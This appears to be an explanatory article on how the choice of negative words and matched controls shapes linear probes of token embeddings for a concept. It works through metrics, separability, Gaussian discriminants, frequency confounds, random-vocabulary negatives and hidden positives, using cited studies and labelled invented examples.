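# Choosing negative words and matched controls when probing token embeddings for a concept

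## Token embeddings, word lists and linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a language model's internal vectors to test whether they carry information about a property, such as the concept "animal". The vectors can be token embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers, one per vocabulary item, that form the model's first representation of any text. The researcher lists words that belong to the concept (positives) and words that do not (negatives). An algorithm looks for a flat boundary between the two groups of vectors, and the researcher counts how many held-out words fall on the correct side. Researchers usually conclude from a high count that the embeddings encode the concept, but whether that conclusion is fair depends largely on the choice of negatives.

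Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Others soon applied the method to sentence embeddings, vision models and the hidden states of a translation network. Most interpretability research since then has studied what models compute in their later layers. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, say there is still comparatively little work on how the embedding matrix develops during training.

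### Rows for input and rows for output

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special symbols. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which in many models has 50,000 to 100,000 entries. The token embedding matrix is a V × d table with one row for each entry, where V is the vocabulary size and d is the number of values in a row. In RoBERTa, a widely used open model from 2019, V is 50,265 and d is 768. Whenever " dog" occurs in a text, the model looks up the same 768 numbers, adds information about position, and passes the result to its first layer.

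The model has a second table at its output end, the readout matrix (also called the unembedding). After the last layer, the model has a hidden state h, a vector computed from the text so far, and uses the readout matrix to score every token that might come next. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write the score of token v as h · w_v, the dot product of h with that token's row in the matrix.

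Some models use one table for both input and output embeddings, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma as examples. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 keep two tables, and Qwen3 ties them only in its smaller versions. In untied models, a word's input row and output row point in almost unrelated directions. Lopardo and colleagues measured a mean cosine similarity of 0.012 between them in an untied version of OLMo-1B (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and the best linear map from one table to the other raised it only to 0.574. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also reports near-orthogonal input and output rows in several untied models.

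A probe fitted on one table will therefore not work unchanged on the other, but the two tables may still organise meaning in similar ways. Papadimitriou and Prince compared distances between words, which do not depend on direction, and found that the input and output rows of the open models Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B came to match human judgements of word similarity in much the same way. In a tied model, the single table resembles an output table more than an input table. After linear alignment, the tied OLMo-1B table had a similarity of 0.719 with the untied output rows and 0.525 with the untied input rows.

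Much of the older evidence about probing word lists comes from word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), two methods that give each word a vector based on the words around it in a large corpus. Like token embeddings, these static vectors stay the same wherever the word occurs. Results for static vectors need not hold for token embeddings, however. A word2vec vector is the method's final output and normally represents a whole word, whereas a token embedding is one component of a larger model, whose later layers can supply information that the embedding lacks.

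Hidden states differ from both because the model computes them for each occurrence of a token. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives the example of "bank", which starts from the same row in "central bank" and "river bank" but can end up with different hidden vectors. The rows are weights, as *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) stresses, and do not depend on the input text.

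An experiment on whole passages shows the size of this gap. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes to detect ambition in passages of one to three sentences, using vectors from every layer of Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) with the last token's embedding row alone and 91% with the hidden state at layer 15 of 32. Averaging all the tokens' embedding rows gave 87%, so the rows together held much of the information before the model had computed any context. These results don't show whether any single word's row encodes "ambition".

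### Several senses in one row, and rows without a word

Each token has a single row, which must represent all its senses. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) describes the senses of a word as lying in linear superposition within its word2vec or GloVe vector, roughly an average weighted toward the frequent senses. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) tested how much of each sense survives in the vector. They used Wikipedia links to assign words to 34 classes such as food, organization and living thing, trained static vectors on the same text, and fitted one binary probe per class, so "apple" should test positive for both food and organization. The probes mostly recovered frequent senses from the single vector, but not rare ones. Multiple senses also complicate word lists. "Lamb", for example, names both an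 animal and a food, so labeling it a negative for "food" is partly false.

Many rows of the embedding matrix do not represent words. Of the 50,688 tokens that Pythia and OLMo share, Papadimitriou and Prince count 28,000 full words and word starts, and the rest are continuations. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted RoBERTa's rows into 200 clusters by their position in embedding space and found 59 that contained only special symbols and word parts. They list 67 as clear groupings by meaning, including one with "animals", "birds", "cats", "dogs" and "dog" nearest its centre. Other clusters shared a capital letter, a part of speech or an ending such as "-ing". A linear probe can exploit any of these regularities. The word list also has to fit the tokenizer. A word that the tokenizer splits has no row of its own, while a common word may have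 several, such as " dog" with its leading space, "dog" without one, and "Dog".

### From a word list to a score

He and colleagues used a fairly standard procedure to fit probes to the readout matrix of Pythia-160M, a small model whose matrix has 768 values per row. They took their positives from WordNet, a database that groups English words into broad categories such as nouns for animals. They assigned a word to a category only if at least 60% of its WordNet entries belonged to it. They then looked up five spellings of each word (lower case and capitalised, each with and without a leading space, and all capitals) and kept those that were single tokens, excluding word-internal fragments. They dropped ten of the 45 categories for having fewer than 20 tokens; nouns for shapes had only nine.

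They used all the remaining rows of the vocabulary, about 50,000, as negatives and weighted the examples so that the two classes counted equally. They split the rows at random, using two-thirds for fitting and one-third for testing, with the same proportion of positives in each part.

Next comes the fit. Logistic regression gives each word a probability of belonging to the concept:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

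Here x is the word's row, w a list of weights of the same length, and b a single number. When w·x + b is above zero, p is above one half and the probe accepts the word. The boundary is the set of points where w·x + b equals zero, and w is the direction at right angles to it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which applies such probes to hidden states, spells out the quantity that the fitting makes as small as possible:

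−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

N is the number of training examples, and y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second is a penalty that grows with the probe's weights, and α sets its strength. He et al. chose among three penalty strengths by cross-validation within the training set, refitted the probe on all of it, and scored the held-out rows once. Across their 35 categories, the median balanced accuracy was 0.499 at initialisation, when the rows were still random, and 0.874 at the end of training (0.841 when all variants of a word were kept on the same side of the split).

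Balanced accuracy is one of several scores in use, and they can disagree badly. Suppose a researcher tests an animal probe on 200 held-out words, 20 of them animals, with this result:

| | Probe accepts | Probe rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Animal (20 words) | 16 | 4 |
| Not an animal (180 words) | 18 | 162 |

Accuracy is the share of all words that the probe classifies correctly, here 178 of 200, or 0.89. A probe that rejected every word would score 0.90, because 180 of the 200 words are negatives. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of positives accepted (16/20 = 0.80) and the share of negatives rejected (162/180 = 0.90), here 0.85. A probe that rejected every word would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as chance.

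Recall is the share of positives accepted, here 0.80. Precision is the share of accepted words that are animals, here 16 of 34, or 0.47. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.59. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, uses the probabilities themselves and needs no cut-off at one half. It is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative in which the positive has the higher p. The example has 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs, and if the animal has the higher p in 3,312 of them, AUC is 0.92.

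The length of the negative list affects some of these scores but not others. If the list had 1,800 negatives of the same difficulty instead of 180, the probe would wrongly accept 180 of them. Precision would fall to 0.08 and F1 to 0.15, while recall and balanced accuracy would stay the same. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report an F1 of 0.747 for logistic regression on 400-dimensional static vectors, against 0.273 for guesses based on class frequency. Comparing that 0.747 with He and colleagues' 0.874 would be a mistake even if both studies had used the same kind of vector.

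### Why a perfect fit on the training words means little

All these scores need to be computed on held-out words, because a probe can separate its training words perfectly even when the data contain no concept. With 20 animals and 20 other words in 768 dimensions, a boundary can be found by solving 40 equations in 768 unknowns, one equation per word (w·x = 1 for a positive, w·x = −1 for a negative). As long as no word's embedding is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for each of the roughly one trillion ways to label the 40 words, including those that put "dog" and "teapot" on one side and "cat" and "Tuesday" on the other. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (Kuchelmeister, 2024) states more generally that the probability of linear separability is 1 when there are at least as many dimensions as points and the data matrix has full rank.

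Longer lists do not escape at once. For n words in d dimensions, with vectors in general position and labels decided by coin toss, a result from the 1960s known as Cover's theorem gives the probability that some boundary through the origin separates them:

P(n, d) = 2^−(n−1) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n−1. At n = 2d, the probability that a perfect boundary exists is exactly one half, and the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives this as the separability threshold in high dimensions. For 768 dimensions, the threshold is 1,536 words. A perfect boundary is nearly certain to exist for 1,400 randomly labelled words and nearly certain not to for 1,700. Few handmade lists are that long. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues had 44,250 training words and at most 400 dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone did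 not make it likely that their linear probes would separate the classes perfectly. A small neural network did better than the linear probes on the same 400-dimensional vectors (F1 of 0.786), and they concluded that the classes are not linearly separable in that space.

Plain logistic regression also has no best solution when the data are separable. If some w separates the training words, a longer w in the same direction gives more extreme probabilities and a lower loss, so the weights grow without limit. The penalty α‖w‖² prevents this. Kuchelmeister notes that with a very small α, the fit behaves like the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two groups, and its position depends on the negatives as much as on the positives.

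Testing a probe on held-out words prevents a perfect fit to the training words from being misleading, but a short list leaves few words for testing. A category with 20 tokens, the minimum that He and colleagues allowed, has about seven positive words in the test set. Getting one more or one fewer of them right changes recall by 14 percentage points and balanced accuracy by seven.

### A score for a contrast

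Belinkov points out that even a high held-out score on a large test set depends on the probing dataset and the choice of classifier as well as on the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that such a result is correlational and does not show that the model relies on the information. With word lists, the choice of negative words matters too. An animal probe of the kind that He and colleagues fitted separates tokens like " dog" from the rest of the vocabulary, which includes word fragments, digits and punctuation marks. Training a probe to separate the same animal tokens from plant names would give a different boundary and probably a different score, but it could just as reasonably be called an animal probe. Both scores describe a contrast between two sets of words, so even before asking whether the model uses the information, it is unclear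 what either score shows about the concept "animal".

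## How the negative words determine what a probe learns

An animal probe trained against plant names and one trained against the whole vocabulary share their positives, so any systematic difference between them comes from the negatives. Probability theory gives that difference exactly. Suppose the word lists were unlimited, and write p(x | positive) for the density of the positives at a point x, which is a measure of how thickly their vectors lie around it. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a vector at x belongs to a positive are

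log-odds(x) = log p(x | positive) − log p(x | negative) + log(n₊/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. The logistic regression loss is smallest when the probe's output w·x + b equals this quantity. The last term does not depend on x, and it vanishes when the two classes count equally. What remains is a comparison of two densities, so a vector scores high if it is more typical of the positives than of the negatives. A vector that is typical of both scores near zero.

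Noise-contrastive estimation, a method for learning the distribution of a dataset, relies on the same fact. The user trains a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) explains that the best such classifier learns the ratio of the data density to the noise density. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) gives the classifier's output as log p(data) − log(ν p(noise)), where ν is the number of noise samples per data sample. Because the user chose the noise distribution and knows its formula, they can add the noise term back to recover the data density. A researcher with a list of negative words has no formula for their density, so they can't remove the effect of the negatives from the result in this way.

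The log-ratio also shows what happens when a researcher swaps one set of negatives for another. Let f be the best score with equal classes. Subtracting one probe from the other gives

f(animals against random words) − f(animals against plants) = log p(x | plants) − log p(x | random words)

The terms for animals cancel, so the right-hand side is the best score for telling plants from random words. An animal probe trained with random words as negatives is therefore the sum of an animal-versus-plant probe and a plant-versus-random-word probe.

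### From two densities to one direction

A linear probe can match the log-ratio exactly only if the log-ratio is itself linear in x. The standard case is two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with different means, μ₊ and μ₋, and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors within a class vary along each axis and which axes vary together. When the two log densities are subtracted, the terms that are quadratic in x cancel because both classes have the same Σ. The remainder is w·x + b, with

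w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

b = −½(μ₊ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₊ − μ₋ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₋) + log(n₊/n₋)

This w is Fisher's linear discriminant (1936), and *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves that logistic regression finds the same direction under these assumptions. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the classes spread widely. The ratio of class sizes affects only b. In the textbook's example, a field has ten galaxies for every star, so b shifts by ln 10 and the boundary moves toward the stars without rotating.

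Changing the negative words changes their mean μ₋, and so the direction of w, even if the positives stay the same. It can also change Σ. The two classes rarely have equal covariances in practice, and Fisher's method averages them, so a varied set of negatives lowers the weight of every axis along which it varies.

How closely real probes follow the formula depends on the fitting method. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) notes that a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes, generally gives a different boundary when the classes overlap or differ in covariance or size. A list of 40 words is also too short to estimate a 768 × 768 covariance matrix well enough to invert it. Adding a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ can help. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) shows that this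 shrinks Σ toward a sphere, and with a very large λ the direction becomes the difference of the means, μ₊ − μ₋.

The best evidence for the Gaussian model comes from hidden states. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, trained logistic regression probes on 24 datasets, covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, and tested them on one another's data. Their theory needs only the scores within each class to be Gaussian, a much weaker condition than Gaussian vectors. It predicts that

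AUC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the gap between the two classes' mean scores, measured in within-class standard deviations. The measured values lay largely on the predicted curve, with nothing fitted to make them do so. Nobody has shown the same for rows of a token embedding matrix. Since those rows fall into many clusters, a random sample of them is unlikely to be a single Gaussian cloud, and the formulas are better read as a guide to which way a score will move than as a forecast of its size.

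### Animals, random words and plants

A small example shows the effect of the negatives in numbers. All the numbers are invented for illustration and come from no model. Suppose embeddings had three axes: whether a word names a living thing, whether it is more like an animal than a plant, and how frequent it is. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 along every axis and no correlation between axes, so Σ⁻¹ drops out and w is simply μ₊ − μ₋. The two classes are equally large. The means are

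- animals: (1, 1, 0.5)
- random words: (0, 0, 0)
- random words matched to the animals on frequency: (0, 0, 0.5)
- plants: (1, 0, 0.5)

A real random sample would include a few animals (hidden positives), which the example ignores.

With these assumptions, the best boundary lies halfway between the two means. If the means are a distance d apart, accuracy is Φ(d/2). Against random words, d = √(1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 1.5 and accuracy is Φ(0.75) = 0.77. Matching on frequency removes the third difference, so d = √2 and accuracy is 0.76. Plants differ from animals on only one axis, so d = 1 and accuracy is 0.69.

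Each probe can also be tested on negatives that it was not trained on. The probe trained on random words has w = (1, 1, 0.5) and a cut-off of 1.125, the score at the halfway point. Animals score 2.25 on average and plants 1.25, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. The average plant scores just above the cut-off, so the probe accepts Φ((1.25 − 1.125)/1.5) = 53% of plants. It accepts 77% of animals, so its balanced accuracy on animals and plants is (0.77 + 0.47)/2 = 0.62. The probe trained on plants has w = (0, 1, 0) and a cut-off of 0.5. Plants and random words both have a mean of 0 on the second axis, so this probe rejects 69% of each.

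| Negatives in training | w | Tested on random words | Tested on frequency-matched random words | Tested on plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Frequency-matched random words | (1, 1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Plants | (0, 1, 0) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

(Invented numbers; balanced accuracy with the same animals throughout.)

The probe trained with plants as negatives is the best of the three at telling animals from plants, but it would look the worst if each probe were scored only on the kind of negatives it was trained with.

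A probe can do badly on new negatives because its cut-off is in the wrong place or because its direction is wrong. In the example, the direction accounts for most of the loss. Moving the first probe's cut-off to the best place for animals and plants raises its balanced accuracy only from 0.62 to 0.63. AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off, also suggests that the direction is the main problem. The first probe has an AUC of 0.68 on animals and plants, calculated with the formula that Ying and colleagues use, compared with 0.76 for the probe trained on plants.

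Class sizes, by contrast, change a probe's cut-off but not its direction. With ten random words per animal and no reweighting, the first probe's cut-off rises by ln 10, or about 2.3, while its AUC stays the same. The probe then classifies 22% of animals correctly instead of 77%, and its balanced accuracy on animals and random words drops to 0.60. Weighting the two classes equally, as He and colleagues did, prevents this.

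### What raises the score and what narrows the probe

The example is one case of a simple rule. When the axes are uncorrelated and scaled to unit variance, the squared distance between the means is a sum over axes, and the axes can be sorted into those that belong to the concept and those that do not:

d² = d²(concept) + d²(irrelevant)

Any irrelevant difference between positives and negatives increases d, and therefore accuracy. In the table, frequency adds only about one point (0.76 to 0.77), but it would add far more if the random words were rarer. If their mean were (0, 0, −1.5), as might happen if the sample were full of obscure tokens, the gap in frequency would grow from 0.5 to 2. Accuracy would rise from 0.77 to 0.89, but w would become (1, 1, 2), and the probe would accept 79% of plants, because plants are as frequent as animals. Its balanced accuracy at telling animals from plants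 would be 0.55, barely better than chance.

Because the distances add as squares, their contributions to accuracy are not additive. A probe using only the original frequency gap of 0.5 would score Φ(0.25) = 0.60, ten points above chance, but the same gap adds about one point when the probe can also use the two concept axes.

Negatives that share part of the concept with the positives have the reverse effect. Plants are living things, so the first axis no longer separates the classes, and the probe gives it no weight. The score falls from 0.76 to 0.69. The probe now detects only part of the concept, so it accepts some things that a probe trained on random words would be more likely to reject. Suppose "robot" sits at (0, 1, 0.5), animal-like but not alive, and similar words scatter around that point. The probe trained on plants accepts 69% of these words, the same rate as for animals, while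 the probe trained on random words accepts 53%.

The researcher has to decide which axes are irrelevant, because the arithmetic doesn't determine this. Being alive, unlike word frequency, is part of what "animal" means on most accounts, but a researcher who wants to know whether embeddings separate animals from other living things has good reason to remove both axes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the need for carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts as one of the two main challenges of probing.

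Matching two classes on the average of a surface property does not guarantee that a probe ignores the property, because it may correlate with other axes within each class. Suppose that animals and plants have the same mean frequency, but within each class, words higher on the animal axis also tend to be more frequent, with a correlation of 0.5. The formula w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) now gives (0, 1.33, −0.67), so the probe puts a negative weight on frequency, and accuracy rises from 0.69 to 0.72. Frequency alone doesn't distinguish animals from plants, but it helps the probe subtract some of the within-class variation from the animal axis.

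### Correlated features when the concept is enough

So far the probe has used frequency because doing so improved its accuracy. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when that feature can't improve its accuracy. They studied methods that use a probe to find a concept, such as gender, in a model's representation and then try to delete it.

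The proof starts from conditions that favour the probe. The vector splits cleanly into concept features and other features, and the concept features alone separate the training examples perfectly. A clean probe uses only the concept features. Its margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples, which are called its margin points. The proof also assumes that the other features separate the two classes among the margin points, though not necessarily among the other examples. Suppose the clean probe is tilted by a small angle θ toward the other features, with the length of w fixed. Each margin point loses distance proportional to θ² along the concept features and gains distance proportional to θ along the others, so for a small enough θ it ends up farther from the boundary. The remaining examples may move closer, but they started farther away, so a small enough tilt keeps them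 beyond the original margin. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin, and a method that maximises the margin will not choose the clean probe.

In an example with four invented words, the first coordinate is position on an animal axis and the second is position on a frequency axis. Two animals sit at (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and two other words sit at (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). The animal axis separates the two classes perfectly, with a margin of 1. Average frequency is 0 in both classes, so the lists are matched on it. But the widest-margin boundary has w in the direction (1, 0.5) and a margin of 1.12, because the two words nearest the boundary differ in frequency. If a word at (−1, 0.5) replaces the negative at (−1, −0.5), the averages no longer match (0 for the animals, 0.5 for the others), but the widest-margin probe gives frequency no weight. Kumar and colleagues prove that when a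 concept occupies a single dimension, the probe uses the other features if and only if they separate the margin points.

Whether this applies to a word probe depends on how the researcher fits it. The proof concerns the widest-margin boundary, which logistic regression approaches only when the penalty is very small. A very strong penalty instead pushes the probe toward the difference of the means. This reverses the result for the four words, so the probe ignores frequency on the original list and uses it slightly after the replacement. Matching the averages therefore keeps the probe from using frequency when the penalty is very strong, but may not when the penalty is very small.

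The length of the list also matters. With 40 words and several hundred dimensions unrelated to the concept, those dimensions can almost always separate the margin points, for the same reason that a probe can perfectly separate 40 randomly labelled words. The assumption of Kumar and colleagues is then easy to satisfy, but much of what the probe learns will be accidents of the particular words, which testing on held-out words should reveal. With thousands of words, the classes may not be separable at all, as Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues concluded for their static vectors, and the proof does not apply. The older argument still applies, because a probe that cannot separate the classes by the concept alone can gain accuracy from any correlated feature. The proof also shows only that the weight on the other features is not zero, not how large it is.

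Kumar and colleagues tested probes on sentence vectors, not on rows of an embedding matrix. In one experiment they fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect contradiction between two sentences, using only examples without negation words such as "no" and "never", so that the classifier would not rely on negation. They then trained a probe to detect negation from the resulting vectors and varied κ, the share of examples in which the negation and contradiction labels agreed. At κ = 0.5, where the labels are unrelated, the probe scored about 50%. Its accuracy rose with κ, even though the vectors were meant to contain no negation feature. In another setting, where the vectors did encode the concept, the probe scored about 94.5% at κ = 0.5, and its accuracy also rose with κ.

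These results support the weaker claim more directly than the stronger one, because in both settings the correlated feature could improve the probe's accuracy. They also support matching, since the false positive result disappeared when the two labels were unrelated. Kumar and colleagues propose measuring how much a probe depends on the correlation by testing it on examples that go against the trend. For an animal list with too many common words, these would be rare animals and common non-animals. They compare the probe's accuracy on these examples with that of a clean probe, trained on data in which the other label does not vary. If the probe scores 0.60 and the clean probe scores 0.80, the "spuriousness score" is |1 − 0.60/0.80| = 0.25.

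An experiment on images suggests that a probe can score well by relying on features correlated with its concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 objects, such as horses, on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each object, they collected 50 images that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe with those images as its positives. Although none of these positives contained the object, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting it, against 81% for the originals. The directions of an object's two probes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity is expected because the first probe was used to select the second one's positives, so the 74% overstates how much of the original score came from correlated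 features. The result still shows that a probe can score well on a concept without being trained on any positive examples of it.

Some probes do not pick up the features of neighbouring concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that linear probes on the final layers of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, scored high on their own concepts and at chance on unrelated ones. The log-ratio predicts this result when a feature is equally common among the positives and the negatives and is uncorrelated with the features that do separate them. A researcher assembling a word list has to choose negatives that meet both conditions.

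## Negatives drawn at random from the vocabulary

A random sample of the vocabulary is the easiest set of negatives to assemble, because the researcher does not have to decide what the concept contrasts with. But random sampling does not balance frequency, spelling or language between the two classes. If the positives differ from the rest of the vocabulary in any of these ways, the probe can use that difference to tell the classes apart.

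### Ways of drawing

In a uniform draw, every vocabulary entry outside the positive list has the same chance of selection. For Pythia's readout matrix, He and colleagues instead used all the other entries as negatives and weighted the classes equally, which gives the same mixture without sampling noise. With 100 positives and 50,000 negatives, for example, each positive would count 500 times as much as each negative.

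Weighting the draw by word frequency gives a very different list from a uniform draw. Suppose word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the word at rank r occurs in proportion to 1/r. In a vocabulary of 400,000 words, the 1,000 most common would supply about 56% of the negatives, compared with 0.25% in a uniform draw, and the top word would supply 7%. Most negatives would be more common than a typical animal name, and many would be function words such as "the" and "of". Frequency would still help a probe separate animals from negatives, but the animal names would now be the rarer words.

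Some researchers draw only whole words. Papadimitriou and Prince count about 45% of the tokens that Pythia and OLMo share as continuations, which this restriction removes. Removing word starts that are not words themselves requires a dictionary.

A narrower option is to draw negatives from a benchmark's other categories. Li, Kteich and colleagues (2023) did this in *Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models* for two benchmarks that listed only positives. They used each word as a negative for five randomly chosen categories it did not belong to. A probe for "weapon" then has negatives such as units of time, but no digits or word fragments. They applied the method to static vectors and to vectors averaged from BERT's hidden states, not to token embeddings.

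### What a uniform draw contains

Vocabularies differ in size and content. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares tokenizers with 32,000 to 200,000 entries. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) breaks down one vocabulary of 64,000 entries into 4 special tokens, 4 markers for programming languages, 256 tokens for raw bytes, 554 single characters, 23 runs of spaces and 63,159 regular tokens. The purely technical entries are few, and most of the variety is among the regular tokens, which include fragments such as "er" and "en".

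Names make up a much larger share. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) examined 38 vocabularies and estimated that 32% of their unique tokens could be proper nouns. Only 62,983 of the 189,558 base words in one English word list were tokens in at least one of the vocabularies.

Many of these groups lie apart from one another in embedding space, which makes them easy for a probe to reject. In *Aligned at the Start*, Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024) linked each token in several input embedding matrices to its nearest neighbours and looked for densely connected groups. At the coarsest setting, Llama 3's 128,256 tokens fell into seven groups, and those of ALBERT, a smaller model, fell into eight. These were mainly names of people and places, adverbs, word fragments and number symbols. Groups of animals and plants appeared only at finer settings.

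Tokens from other languages can be easy negatives in one model and wrongly labelled as negatives in another. Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) found in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* that a linear classifier could separate writing systems in the token embeddings of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, with an average accuracy of 99.2%. A probe with English animal names as positives could therefore reject nearly all Chinese or Arabic tokens by script alone. In mT5, another multilingual model, a token's 50 nearest neighbours came from 7.61 writing systems on average, and many were translations. The Chinese token for "dog" may lie close to the English one in mT5, and would be wrongly labelled a negative if it were drawn.

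The mix of tokens among the negatives affects the score even if the probe stays the same. Suppose an animal probe accepts 80% of animal words, rejects 99% of easy negatives (fragments, numbers and foreign-script tokens), and rejects 70% of non-animal English words. If 60% of the negatives are easy and the rest are English words, the probe rejects 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 87% of them, and its balanced accuracy is 0.84. If all the negatives are English words, its balanced accuracy is 0.75. Two studies that both report "random negatives" may therefore have used tests of very different difficulty.

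### Ten psychological word lists against random words

Sutton and Cristianini (2020), in *On the Learnability of Concepts*, drew negatives uniformly at random to test static word vectors. They treat any set of words as a concept and call it learnable if a classifier trained on a random part of the set recognises the rest. Their ten concepts were word lists from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a social psychology project whose researchers compile and validate the lists by hand. The lists covered positive emotions, negative emotions, anger, affect in general, biological processes, health, family, work, social processes and "relativity" (words such as "area" and "exit"). They ranged from 54 words for family to 908 for affect.

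For each list, they took a random half of the words for training and added an equal number of words drawn uniformly from the rest of the vocabulary. They then trained a logistic regression classifier, implemented as a single-layer perceptron with a sigmoid output and a cross-entropy loss. The test set was the other half of the list and a second random sample of the same size, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times with new draws and averaged the results. They used pretrained GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors.

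They also ran two controls. In one, they replaced the LIWC list with 400 words drawn at random from the vocabulary, again 1,000 times. In the other, they kept the LIWC lists but replaced every word's vector with random numbers from a Gaussian distribution.

| Vectors | Lowest LIWC accuracy | Highest LIWC accuracy | Random lists, average | Random lists, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.884 (family) | 0.937 (relativity) | 0.500 | 0.547 |
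| word2vec | 0.874 (family) | 0.923 (negative emotions) | 0.498 | 0.545 |
| fastText | 0.886 (affect) | 0.966 (family) | 0.500 | 0.51 |

With random vectors, the ten LIWC lists scored between 0.494 and 0.506. All five scores for affect in the table are identical for word2vec and fastText, which looks like a copying error, and the next-lowest fastText score is 0.917.

No random list reached the score of any LIWC list, so Sutton and Cristianini report p < 0.001 for each. The comparison slightly favors the shorter LIWC lists, because the random lists all had 400 words and shorter lists give more variable scores. The family list left only 54 words in each test set. By the binomial distribution, the best of 1,000 random lists of that size would score about 0.72, far below 0.884, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the LIWC scores.

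Word frequency may explain part of the scores on the LIWC lists. Sutton and Cristianini describe the words in those lists as common, whereas a uniform draw from a vocabulary of several hundred thousand words yields mostly rare ones. Neither control could reveal this effect. The random word lists came from the same pool as the negatives, so both classes had the same distribution of frequencies, and a probe would score 0.5 even if the vectors encoded frequency perfectly. Random vectors contain no information about frequency or meaning, so that control would also give 0.5.

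The claim that frequency raised the LIWC scores is an inference from the design, because Sutton and Cristianini report no word frequencies and did not test negatives of similar frequency. But word vectors carry frequency information, and the effect could be large. In the Gaussian model, if the LIWC words and the random words differed in frequency by two within-class standard deviations, a probe that used only frequency would score Φ(1) = 0.84. The narrow range of the GloVe scores fits this explanation, because all ten lists consist of common words. It also fits the simpler explanation that GloVe encodes all ten meanings well.

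Sutton and Cristianini then compared the three methods by using each to train 300-dimensional embeddings on the same copy of Wikipedia. The mean AUC was 0.968 for fastText, 0.958 for GloVe and 0.922 for word2vec, and fastText beat GloVe on eight of the ten lists (p = 0.0088). They treat AUC as a measure of an embedding's quality. Using the same word lists and the same kind of negatives for every method makes the comparison fairer, but a method could still score higher because its embeddings encode word frequency more strongly.

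### Hidden positives

A random draw will sometimes pick a word that belongs to the concept but is missing from the list. Suppose that a share π of the negatives in a balanced test are hidden positives. A perfect detector accepts every listed positive. It also accepts the hidden ones, which count as errors, and rejects the remaining 1 − π of the negatives. Its balanced accuracy is

(1 + (1 − π))/2 = 1 − π/2

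If 10% of the negatives belong to the concept, the highest score that a perfect detector can earn is 0.95.

The same reasoning works for an imperfect probe. Let r be the share of concept words that it accepts and f the share of other words that it accepts. If it treats hidden and listed positives alike, it accepts (1 − π)f + πr of the words labelled negative. Its measured balanced accuracy is then

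½ + (1 − π)(r − f)/2

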